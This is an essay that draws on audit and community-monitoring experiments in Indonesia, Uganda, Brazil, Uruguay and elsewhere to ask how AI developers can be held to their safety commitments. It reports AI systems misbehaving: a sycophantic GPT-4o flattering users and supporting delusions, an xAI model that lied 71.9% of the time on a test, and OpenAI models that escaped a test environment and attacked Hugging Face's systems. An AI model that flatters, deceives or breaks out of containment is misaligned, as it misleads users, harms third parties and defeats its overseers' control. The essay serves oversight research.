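Villagers may also have been unable to see the missing rock. Olken (2009), in *Corruption Perceptions vs. Corruption Reality*, compared the engineers' measurements with a survey of 3,691 people in the same villages. The villagers' suspicions were only slightly informative. If missing spending was 10% higher than average, villagers were 0.8% more likely to report any corruption in the project. They could tell when the team had paid too much for materials, but not when it had billed for too large a quantity, which was how nearly all the missing money was hidden.

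This weakens part of the case for free-riding. Olken argued in the earlier paper that villagers knew more about theft of materials than about theft of wages. His evidence was that their suspicions tracked overpriced materials. But overpricing explained almost none of the missing money on average, because some villages reported prices above the market level and others reported prices below it. Free-riding probably still played a part, since villagers' suspicions did not track missing wages either, yet the invitations reduced missing wages. A worker at a meeting can ask what the accounts show for his own labour, whereas checking the rock would take digging and some training.

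### Who hands out the forms

Comment forms distributed by schools reduced missing spending on the main road by 5 to 9 points, depending on the method, with p-values from 0.023 to 0.150. Missing spending did not fall when neighbourhood heads handed out the same forms.

The likely reason is that neighbourhood heads, who were connected to the village government, gave the forms to people who would speak well of the project. On a scale from 0 to 1, the project's average rating was 0.43 on forms the heads distributed and 0.39 on forms schools distributed. The reviews were better in villages where more money was missing. Economists call it elite capture when the people a process should hold to account gain control of it.

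But capture doesn't explain everything, because invitations without comment forms had no clear effect on total missing spending even when schools distributed them. Villagers may have needed both an independent channel and a safe way to complain.

### Did the audits discourage the villagers?

The average effect of participation combines villages that expected an audit with villages that almost certainly would not get one. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the data to separate the two groups. They treated invitations with and without comment forms as one program and focused on villages where schools had distributed the invitations.

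Average missing spending on the main road, in percent, was as follows.

| Audit probability | No invitations | Invitations through schools | Invitations through neighbourhood heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 30.3 | 21.2 | 30.5 |
| 100% | 19.2 | 20.1 | 18.2 |

Where an audit was unlikely, community participation through schools seems to have worked almost as well as an audit. Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that it cut missing spending by 8.3 points, after adjusting for differences between subdistricts. Where an audit was certain, participation through schools had no measurable effect.

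One possible explanation is that villagers made less effort because they expected the auditors to deal with any theft. The meeting records offer some support for this. Invitations raised the chance of serious action against a problem by 2.1 percentage points where there was no audit, but did not raise it where there was one (p = 0.013 for the difference). However, invitations increased discussion of corruption by about the same amount in both groups, and the differences in attendance and speaking were small enough to be due to chance.

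The evidence that audits weakened the effect of participation is weak. In the main analysis, participation reduced missing spending by 8.3 points without an audit and had no effect with one, but the difference between these results has a p-value of 0.09. The p-value rose to 0.24 when Gonzalez and colleagues adjusted for engineering teams instead of subdistricts, and it was about 0.5 with culverts and other side works included. If neighbourhood heads' villages are added back in, participation without an audit reduces missing spending by only 4.1 points, which could be chance. Splitting an experiment into smaller groups after the fact also makes it more likely that a striking difference will appear by chance.

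Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that well-run participation is as effective as an audit and almost three times as cost-effective, with a net gain of $714 per village. But the two estimates of effectiveness, 7.1 points for participation and 7.8 for audits, each have a standard error of four or five points, so one could be much better than the other. In comparing costs, they assume that participation costs no money, although somebody has to print and collect hundreds of forms, and the original project also paid for snacks.

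Still, given the reanalysis, the experiment provides good evidence that audits from above reduced theft, and fairly good evidence that participation run through local officials did not. It does not establish that audits work better than participation when villagers have a channel independent of those officials and no auditor is coming.

### Wages and rocks in AI

If free-riding and poor visibility explain the Indonesian results, outsiders should be good at catching an AI developer's failures when the failures are visible and harm them personally, but poor at catching failures that harm nobody in particular and leave no visible trace.

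Customers who pay for a model notice when it gets worse at their work and want it fixed, much as workers notice a missing wage. In September 2025, Anthropic admitted that its own evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", in a postmortem quoted by the blogger Willison (2025). Users complained again the following spring, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three product changes, which the company had corrected by 20 April 2026. Neither case involved a broken safety commitment, but in both, users noticed a problem that mattered to them.

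A case closer to safety occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users had widely reported that it flattered them and even supported delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). The company's tests had missed the problem. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on sycophancy* that its evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it.

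That last detail shows a limit of relying on users. Someone who enjoys flattery has no reason to complain about it, even if it is bad for them. OpenAI also wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. The public caught this failure because it was blatant and many people disliked it, but a subtler version might have earned good ratings for months.

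Many of the promises in safety frameworks are more like the rock under the road. If a developer skips a biology test, runs it on an earlier model, or makes little effort to draw out the model's abilities, customers don't immediately get worse answers. The harm is a somewhat higher chance of a disaster, spread over millions of people. A published score also looks much the same whether or not the testers tried hard. Poor protection of model weights is similar, at least until somebody steals them.

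No study has compared how often outsiders catch these two kinds of failure at AI developers, so this part of the comparison is an inference from the road projects. A clear weakness of that inference is that Javanese villagers had no specialists whose job was to look for missing rock, whereas nonprofits such as METR employ people to examine AI models. Paying specialists reduces free-riding but doesn't give them access to a developer's internal records. A later section covers what they can achieve without that access.

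For hidden failures, then, the road results favour an auditor with the right to inspect. They also suggest that the auditor should do more than read files. BPKP's auditors mostly found gaps in the paperwork, and an auditor who sees only an AI developer's documents might likewise be able to tell that a test log is missing but not whether anyone ran the test. The engineers learned more because they dug up the road. The equivalent for an AI auditor would be to rerun some of the developer's tests.

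A developer's employees can see things that customers can't, including whether a promised test took place. If they can complain only through their managers, or if the developer picks which outsiders get to comment, the responses may be as favourable as the comment forms that the neighbourhood heads collected in Indonesia. A channel that runs directly to a regulator or an independent auditor would avoid this. The Indonesian evidence for such a channel comes from one part of one experiment, but the channel is cheap compared with an audit.

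The reanalysis doesn't give regulators a reason to choose between audits and public scrutiny. Even if audits made villagers less active, villages with both had about as little money missing as those with audits alone. BPKP also visited every village it had promised to visit. With AI, the greater danger is that users and researchers relax because a law requires an audit, and the audit then turns out to be superficial.

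## When can people without audit powers hold developers to their word?

In Olken's study, villagers did little to stop theft from their road projects, even when they were invited to the meetings. Other researchers have since tried community monitoring in clinics, forests and a farm program, with mixed results. It seems to work when the people monitoring personally lose something if the work goes badly, can tell what went wrong, and can get a response from someone with power over the offender. The people who watch AI developers rarely meet all three conditions. Nonprofits can read what the companies publish, and employees know much of what happened inside, but neither can order a company to open its records.

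### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

The most encouraging result came from Uganda, where Martina Björkman and Jakob Svensson studied 50 rural clinics and chose half by lottery for a monitoring program (*Power to the People*, 2009). Local organizations gave each community a report card on its clinic, then held meetings at which residents and health workers agreed on improvements. A year later, under-five mortality was about a third lower in these communities than in the control group, and clinic use was about a fifth higher.

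Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017), in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*, found that the gains lasted with very little follow-up. They also tested a program that encouraged people to take part but gave them no information about staff performance, and it had no effect on care or health. The report cards that provided this information were the most expensive part of the original program, according to J-PAL's *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*.

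About ten years after the original trial, a much larger one copied its program as closely as possible and mostly failed to reproduce the gains. In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) studied 187 health centres, divided between the full program and a control group, and followed 7,288 households. Another 189 centres received only parts of the program, and their results did not change the overall conclusion. Facilitators presented report cards that compared each centre with its district's average. They helped residents and staff write separate action plans, brought the two groups together to agree on a "social contract", and returned every six months to check progress.

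After 20 months, the program had no measurable effect on child mortality, other health outcomes or the number of people using the centres. Care improved by 0.07 standard deviations, well below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a weak effect. The most useful gain was that the centres became 5.9 percentage points less likely to run out of key drugs. Staff may have ordered drugs on time or stolen fewer of them. In the survey, 88% of households named health workers selling drugs on the side as an important cause of bad service.

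Public pressure probably did not cause even these small improvements. Residents in the program monitored the staff no more than those in the control group did, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but a tiny increase. Health workers seem to have responded to the program itself, perhaps because it made them feel watched.

Raffler and colleagues doubt that even well-organized residents could have punished a bad health worker. Residents also had trouble telling who was at fault. A report card could show that a centre performed worse than its neighbours, but not whether the staff were lazy or the government had failed to send supplies, so the staff could always blame the government.

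The effect on the quality of care was nearly twice as large where local government officials, who can discipline health workers, attended the meetings. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and they did not randomize attendance, so officials may have attended mainly where staff were already willing to improve. Another experiment that Raffler and colleagues cite also suggests that the power to impose consequences matters. When voters in Uganda received information about their politicians' performance, the politicians improved only in competitive constituencies, where voters had a real chance of removing them.

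Starting conditions may also explain why the two clinic trials had different results. Health in Uganda had improved a lot between them, and in the later trial the program still reduced child mortality in the areas where it had been highest. Similar health programs in other countries tended to achieve more where child mortality was worse. If this carries over to AI, public scrutiny should help most with gross failures, such as a developer publishing no safety framework, and less with a developer that follows most of its framework but cuts corners on the rest.

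### Forests, wells and phone calls

People who depend on a forest or a shared water supply have a direct stake in protecting it. Slough and colleagues (2021) coordinated experiments in six countries, introducing community monitoring of such resources in 400 communities and leaving 347 others for comparison. EGAP's *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, a brief from a research network on governance, reports that monitoring led to modest reductions in resource use and modest improvements in people's knowledge and satisfaction.

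The results were less encouraging in Ceará, Brazil, where the resource was groundwater. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports low uptake in the 80 communities that were supposed to start monitoring, despite careful preparation. Communities were less likely to begin where leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. Groundwater is also harder to monitor than a forest, where anyone walking through can see a felled tree, because checking a well takes equipment and someone willing to do it regularly.

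The Brazilian communities at least controlled the water they were monitoring, so they could use less if they found they were using too much. Somebody who finds that an AI developer has skipped a test can only complain about it.

An experiment in the Indian state of Telangana dealt with this problem by sending the public's information straight to the government. The state was distributing nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers through local officials. In randomly selected areas, officials knew beforehand that callers would phone farmers to measure how well the distribution had gone. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) found that this reduced the number of farmers who did not receive their money by 7.8%. The overall gain was small because most farmers were getting paid anyway, but the monitoring cost only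 3.6 cents for each extra dollar that reached a farmer.

The farmers only had to answer the phone, and each knew whether the money had arrived. They did not need to organize, attend a meeting or accuse a powerful neighbour. This removed most of the free-riding that discouraged Olken's villagers.

### What a watchdog found in a safety report

The outsiders who watch AI developers most closely are specialists. The Midas Project, for example, tracks changes to the companies' safety policies and looks for violations. Its staff are paid to do this, so they don't need a personal stake like the farmers', but they have to work mainly from what the companies publish.

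In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the framework and therefore California's SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework requires special safeguards to stop models with High cyber capability from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

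The Midas Project's evidence came from OpenAI's own safety report. In the introduction, OpenAI wrote that it was activating the safeguards associated with the High rating. Much later, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, according to Gallagher's article on the Midas Project's findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

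OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded from proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

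Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own. It also said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That complaint seems fair even if OpenAI's reading is correct, since explaining a rule in the same report that announces the release gives nobody a chance to object.

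The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling on the allegation appears to have followed in the ten months since.

The Midas Project could show that OpenAI's actions were hard to reconcile with the framework's text. It could not determine whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy, because it did not have the full test results or the advisory group's reasoning. On OpenAI's reading of the framework, whether the company broke its promise depends on whether the model had that capability. An auditor with access to the model and the records could at least have examined that question.

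People have found other apparent violations by comparing published documents. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. This case is relatively easy to judge because xAI had published both the limit and a score that exceeded it.

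A dispute over Google's Gemini models was harder for outsiders to settle. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. In February 2026, the company updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later said that Google had also run additional evaluations that confirmed the updated model was safe to launch. Outsiders could see the jump in performance and ask Google about it, but they could not check its answer.

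In all these cases, the watchdog relied on the developer to publish the evidence against itself. xAI would have been less exposed to criticism if it had set a vague limit, and OpenAI if it had published a shorter report. SB 53 only partly reduces this dependence, because developers still decide much of what goes into the reports it requires.

### When somebody gets hurt

Outsiders can learn much more when a failure damages their own property. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data, announced that an automated attacker had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours. KQED reported that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models were responsible, including one it had not yet released. The models had escaped from a test environment. Hugging Face had an obvious reason to investigate, and it could examine its own servers without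 asking OpenAI for anything.

Officials responded quickly. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) sent OpenAI a multistate letter citing press coverage, including a Reuters report in which unnamed sources said the company had not noticed the attack for a week. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) gives the coalition's size as 15 states.

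OpenAI also brought in METR to investigate the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had given METR and Redwood, another outside group, data from only a limited period, and whether the two groups had received unrestricted access to the logs. The letter cited public posts, including one by Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI.

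This is the closest example in AI to the Telangana arrangement. Information from a victim, journalists, outside evaluators and at least one employee reached officials who could demand answers. But the case began with a break-in at another company, and a carelessly run biology test would leave no such victim to supply information.

### What employees know and whom they can tell

Some commitments can fail without leaving evidence for outsiders to find. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said it had put the company under heavy pressure to conclude that its models did not have the dangerous abilities in question. Reaching certain thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept building. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. If a developer did, its published report could look normal,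 and only the people who took part in the decision would know something was wrong.

In 2024, 13 people, most of them current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter asking for protection from retaliation. They wrote that employees were "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public", according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They also said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies.

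SB 53 protects some of these employees, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the company has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments, which also weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

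An ordinary engineer who notices a misreported test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also does not protect employees who take concerns to a journalist or an outside evaluator, the people most likely to understand those concerns and make them public.

OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026 shows why this matters. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say publicly what the researchers had done.

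The researchers gave a different account in public posts and a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). Korbak wrote that the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

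Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. Both could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken an information policy while doing safety work the company had assigned them. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, including details that would help someone attack its systems. But if the boundary between answering an evaluator's questions and leaking is unclear, cautious employees will say less to evaluators. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety, though no one has measured whether it did.

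Some insiders avoid this risk by leaving first. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The speaker of the New York City Council then asked him to testify at a 5 October hearing alongside representatives of AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A warning like this can influence legislation, but it is less useful to an auditor than a short message saying that a particular test never took place.

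### From a complaint to an audit

Outsiders and employees can detect different violations.

| Possible violation | What outsiders can see | What employees can see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes no framework, or no report with a new model | The missing document | The same, and often the reason |
| A published score exceeds a published limit | Both numbers | The same, and how the company justified the release |
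| The developer skips a test or runs it on an earlier model | Usually nothing, unless the report gives it away | The testers know |
| Testers make little effort to draw out a model's abilities | Sometimes a clue, if outsiders get better results from the released model | The testers know |
| The developer has weak grounds for judging a risk "sufficiently minimized" | The published reasons | Those involved in the decision know the rest |

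Employees know more than outside watchdogs about almost every commitment, but they have more to lose by sharing what they know, including their jobs. A watchdog can publish an allegation without that risk, but may not be able to prove it. If an authority could open an audit in response to a complaint from either, neither would need to prove the whole case.

Under the deterrence condition, credible complaints can lower the penalty needed to deter violations. In the earlier example, the authority audited one release in 25, and the penalty for skipping a test had to exceed $1 billion. Suppose that a skipped test also has a 30% chance of producing a credible complaint, and that the authority audits after every such complaint. A violator's chance of an audit rises from 4% to about 33%, and the necessary penalty falls to about $122 million. If fear of dismissal reduced the chance of a complaint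 from 30% to 5%, the necessary penalty would rise to about $455 million.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But complaints, unlike extra random audits, mostly raise the audit probability for developers that break their promises. They should raise the detection rate too, since an auditor who knows which test to ask about is less likely to miss the problem. The authority would have to screen out false complaints from rivals or angry former employees, for instance by requiring each complaint to identify a specific commitment and the evidence that the developer broke it. It would also need to keep some random audits, or developers would be free to break any promise that only a few loyal employees know about.

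Existing laws provide parts of such a system. The EU's AI Office already has the power to act on a complaint. California's attorney general can receive reports from employees, but the state has no regular auditor to send. Once the Illinois audits begin, auditors could use complaints to decide which tests to examine closely, if employees can contact them directly.

An auditor could also copy the phone calls in Telangana. Before a release, it would announce that it planned to contact a random sample of the employees who worked on the safety tests. It would then ask each of them a few factual questions, such as which version of the model they tested, on what date, and whether anyone cut the testing short. Employees would not have to decide whether to become whistleblowers. Because the auditor chose the names at random, a manager could not conclude that an employee who spoke to the auditor had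 complained.

No one has tried this at an AI developer, and it would probably work less well than it did with the farmers. A farmer whose payment never arrives has good reason to say so. An employee who owns shares in the developer could lose money by answering truthfully, and if only three people ran a test, their manager could easily guess which of them had talked.

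## How much more compliance does a higher chance of audit buy?

In several experiments, raising the chance of an audit from small to substantial reduced violations. How much they fell depended on what auditors could prove and what happened to the people they caught. It is less clear that the exact probability matters. When an Indian regulator doubled inspections at randomly chosen factories, pollution barely changed. There are few enough frontier AI developers for an authority to audit all of them, so the harder decision is which models, claims, dates and records to examine.

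### One increase, three results

Brazil has about 5,500 municipalities, which spend federal money on clinics, schools and roads. Since 2003 the federal audit agency, the CGU, has chosen some of them for audit by televised lottery. For *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2011) worked with the agency to raise the odds for a randomly chosen group. In May 2009, the CGU wrote to the mayors of these 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of the municipalities a year later. That gave each a 25% chance of an audit, compared with about 5% a year elsewhere.

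When the year ended, auditors visited 30 of the 120 municipalities with higher audit risk and 30 control municipalities. For some comparisons, the researchers added 60 control municipalities that the CGU had audited two months earlier. In procurement, the auditors looked for fake tenders, contracts steered to favoured firms, payments above the winning bid, and purchases that officials had split up to avoid a competitive auction. The share of purchases with evidence of corruption was about 15 percentage points lower in the municipalities with higher audit risk, and the share of audited money involved was about 10 points lower. Most of the improvement came from purchases where officials could limit who competed. Open auctions had less corruption to begin with, and the higher audit risk didn't reduce it.

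The same letters had no measurable effect on local health care, although many patients reported being unable to see a doctor when they needed one or finding the clinic closed. They also had no effect on Bolsa Família, a program that pays cash to poor families, where most households were already following the rules.

Zamboni and Litschig attribute the difference to what an audit can prove and how severe the penalties are. Procurement officials must document every step of a purchase, so an audit can produce evidence that a prosecutor can use, and the officials risk fines and prison. When a patient says the clinic was closed and the staff say it was open, an auditor who arrives later can't tell who is right, and the worst penalty the staff face is dismissal. In the cash program, neighbours and local administrators can see how many children a family has, so cheating was risky even without an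 audit. This explanation fits the deterrence condition, but the researchers couldn't test it directly because they had no data on the sanctions that followed the audits.

The study also could not rule out that officials stole from the municipality's own revenue instead, since the CGU audits only federal transfers, or that they waited until the higher audit risk ended after one year.

### Letters to taxpayers

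Tax offices can cheaply test the effect of threatening an audit by mailing letters. In January 1995, Minnesota's revenue department wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine the returns they were about to file, and that it might also review earlier years if it found irregularities. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared these taxpayers with about 3,400 others who received no letter.

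Among people with incomes up to $100,000, who made up 97% of taxpayers, the letter raised state tax payments by $87 on average, or about 6%. That figure overstates the effect on a typical taxpayer because the department had deliberately included extra business owners and people with low incomes. After reweighting to match the population, the gain was $41, which could be chance (p = 0.095). The balance people owed when they filed, a more precise measure, rose more clearly, by $51 (p = 0.004). Offering a separate group extra help with their taxes had no net effect on what they paid.

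The response came mainly from people with more opportunity to cheat. Those with business or farm income who also paid estimated tax (quarterly payments on income from which no employer withholds tax) paid $186 more, an increase of almost 10%. Everyone else paid $36 more. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 2001), a separate analysis of the same experiment, found no statistically significant effect among people who had no self-employment or farm income and paid no estimated tax.

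*Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The audits uncovered almost no evasion on income reported to the authority by third parties such as employers and banks, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer reported. Both the earlier audits and the letters increased self-reported income, but neither affected income that third parties had reported.

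The tax office can catch unreported wages by comparing a worker's return with the employer's report, so auditors don't need to spend time looking for them.

Among Minnesota taxpayers with incomes above $100,000, however, Blumenthal and colleagues found that reported tax fell sharply in the group that received the letter. Coleman considered the average too erratic to interpret because a few people's incomes had changed enormously, but a test less sensitive to extreme cases also pointed to a modest decline. In an earlier paper, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998) suggested that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation, which would give them a reason to start with a low figure.

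The high-income sample was small, and the experiment didn't test the negotiation model, which is an explanation for a surprising result. Still, a frontier developer with a large legal department is probably more like the high-income taxpayers than like a farmer. If it expects an audit, it might publish a more guarded report and leave the auditor to argue for the rest.

### Does the exact percentage matter?

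The letters in Minnesota could have worked because recipients calculated that cheating was no longer profitable, or because a letter from the tax office frightened them. To separate these explanations, Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send certified letters to more than 20,000 small and medium-sized firms (*Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, 2017). They studied value added tax, for which the authority depended on audits because it could not automatically compare one firm's invoices with another's.

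Every firm in the main sample received a letter. Some letters contained only general information, while others also gave the chance of an audit over the next three years and the usual penalty for evasion. The researchers calculated these figures from random samples of 50 similar firms, so the stated chance varied by luck from 2% to 25% without the authority saying anything false.

Adding the statistics raised tax payments by 6.3% over the following year, enough to eliminate about a quarter of estimated evasion. But the size of the stated chance seemed to make no difference. Payments rose by 8.8% among firms whose letters gave the lowest chances of audit (2% to 5%) and by 5.6% among those whose letters gave the highest (19% to 25%).

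In a survey nine months later, firms that had received no information about audits guessed on average that their chance of one was 41%, when the real figure was about 12%. Firms that had received the statistics guessed 35%. The letters had apparently made owners more careful about paying their taxes even while lowering their estimates of the chance of an audit. Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that the owners responded to fear rather than to a calculation.

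Fear probably played a part, but the evidence that the stated percentage doesn't matter is weaker than it looks. The survey comparison included only about 500 firms. For each extra percentage point in the letter, a firm's own estimate of its audit risk rose by only about 0.4 points, and even that could be noise. Many owners may have ignored or forgotten the number. The margin of error is also wide enough that a stated chance of 20% could have raised payments by about 6% more than a stated chance of 5%. Bérgolo and colleagues reply that firms following the standard theory would have responded more strongly than that, even if they had only partly absorbed the number.

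In a separate test, the Uruguayan authority wrote to about 4,000 high-risk firms, telling each that it had either a 25% or a 50% chance of an audit the next year, and committed to auditing at those rates. The firms facing 50% paid roughly 9% more tax than those facing 25% (p = 0.07). The researchers discount this result because the 50% group had paid less than the 25% group before the letters went out, by nearly as much.

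Other evidence does suggest that compliance rises with the chance of audit. People responded more to the Danish letters that promised a certain audit than to those that gave a 50% chance. Bérgolo and colleagues also cite laboratory games in which students evaded less as the audit rate rose, though the effect was smaller than the theory predicts.

Together, these results suggest that compliance rises quickly when people first come to see an audit as a real possibility, and more slowly after that. Consistent with this, the 20-point increase in Brazil had about as large an effect as Olken's increase from 4% to 100% in Indonesia. But the two studies measured different kinds of corruption under different penalties, so their results can't be plotted on one curve.

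These results are averages over many people, and a single company may respond quite differently. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by skipping a test and would face a $100 million penalty, that auditors notice half of skipped tests, and that half of their findings lead to a penalty. If the developer calculates as the theory assumes, it will comply once the audit probability passes 40%. Raising the probability from 25% to 50% would therefore make it comply, while raising it from 4% to 25% would have no effect. Across a thousand firms with different gains, compliance would rise smoothly with the audit probability, but across half a dozen developers it would rise in jumps, and a regulator doesn't know each developer's threshold.

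Developers may also be harder to scare than the Uruguayan owners, who ran small firms and faced the tax office personally. A company whose lawyers can estimate the risk of an audit is more likely to act on the real probability. Even in Uruguay, the effect of the letters fell by more than half in the second year and was no longer statistically significant, so an authority can't rely on announcing audits for long.

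### More inspections, or better-chosen ones?

Workplace safety research measures the effect of an inspection itself rather than the threat of one. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in California that the state had inspected at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs at the inspected firms, with no detectable effect on their sales or employment.

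Johnson, Levine and Toffel later studied a larger federal program run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The agency listed workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, then held a lottery among many of them to decide which to inspect. The study covered 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over the year of the inspection and the next three years (p = 0.07).

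The true effect of an inspection was probably somewhat larger, because OSHA never reached about a fifth of the workplaces it had chosen and later inspected about a quarter of those it had not. Adjusting only for the missed visits gives an estimate of about 0.8 serious injuries prevented per inspection. Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so if that estimate is right, OSHA spent only a little over $4,000 for each serious injury it prevented.

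A pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had a more discouraging result. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator normally decides which plants to visit, but the researchers required it to allocate the extra visits at random. Compliance with the pollution limits improved only slightly.

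The regulator already concentrated its inspections on the plants it thought were dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the worst could expect as many as ten. The random visits therefore went mostly to plants that were not extreme polluters, on which the regulator rarely imposed heavy costs. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the control group.

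Duflo and colleagues then modeled the regulator's choices and simulated other policies. In the simulations, inspections cut pollution three times as much when the regulator chose the plants as when the same number of inspections were assigned at random. This figure depends on the model, since the experiment did not compare the two directly. Targeting was much better than none even though, they found, the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted.

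### When to choose at random

Targeting helps because it raises the chance of audit for violators without raising it equally for everyone else. Suppose an authority oversees 100 firms, 20 of which break the rules, and can carry out 20 audits. A warning sign appears at 60% of the violators and 10% of the honest firms, so the authority flags 12 violators and 8 honest firms. The table compares an ordinary violator with one that has learned to avoid showing the sign.

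| How the authority uses its 20 audits | Audit probability for an ordinary violator | For a violator that hides the sign |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 20% | 20% |
| All on flagged firms | 60% | 0% |
| 15 on flagged firms, 5 at random on the others | About 48% | About 6% |

Targeting triples the risk for most violators but eliminates it for any that can hide. The mixed rule keeps most of the benefit while leaving every violator at some risk. If the authority expects many violators to learn to hide, it should make more of its audits random.

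Random selection also protects against a biased inspector, who might spare friends or harass critics. It also lets the authority test the warning sign it uses to flag firms. If auditors find as many violations among unflagged firms as among flagged ones, the sign is useless, and an authority that audited only flagged firms would never find out. OSHA's lottery similarly let researchers measure what the inspections achieved, even though the agency had first narrowed its list to dangerous workplaces.

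Telling firms that audits target evaders can also deter evasion. One of the Uruguayan letters told owners that evading taxes doubled their chance of an audit, and it raised payments by 7.4%, about as much as the letter with the audit statistics.

### What to sample at an AI developer

Under annual audits like those Illinois will require, every large developer is certain to face an auditor. But a developer breaks its commitments by skipping a particular test or misreporting a particular result, so the deterrent is the chance that the auditor will examine that item.

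Suppose a developer's reports for the year contain 200 checkable claims, and an auditor has time to trace 10 of them, chosen at random, back to the raw results. Each claim has a 5% chance of being traced, the same as the annual audit risk in Brazil's control group. If auditors catch half of the false claims they examine and half of those findings lead to a penalty, the penalty has to be more than 80 times the developer's gain from a false claim to make such claims unprofitable on average.

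An auditor could sample several things, depending on the violation it is looking for.

| What the auditor selects | What it then does | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Models, including minor updates and models in internal use | Reviews all the promised tests for that model | Tests that the developer skipped because a release seemed unimportant |
| Claims in published reports | Traces each one to raw results, or repeats the test | Misreported scores, or tests on an earlier version |
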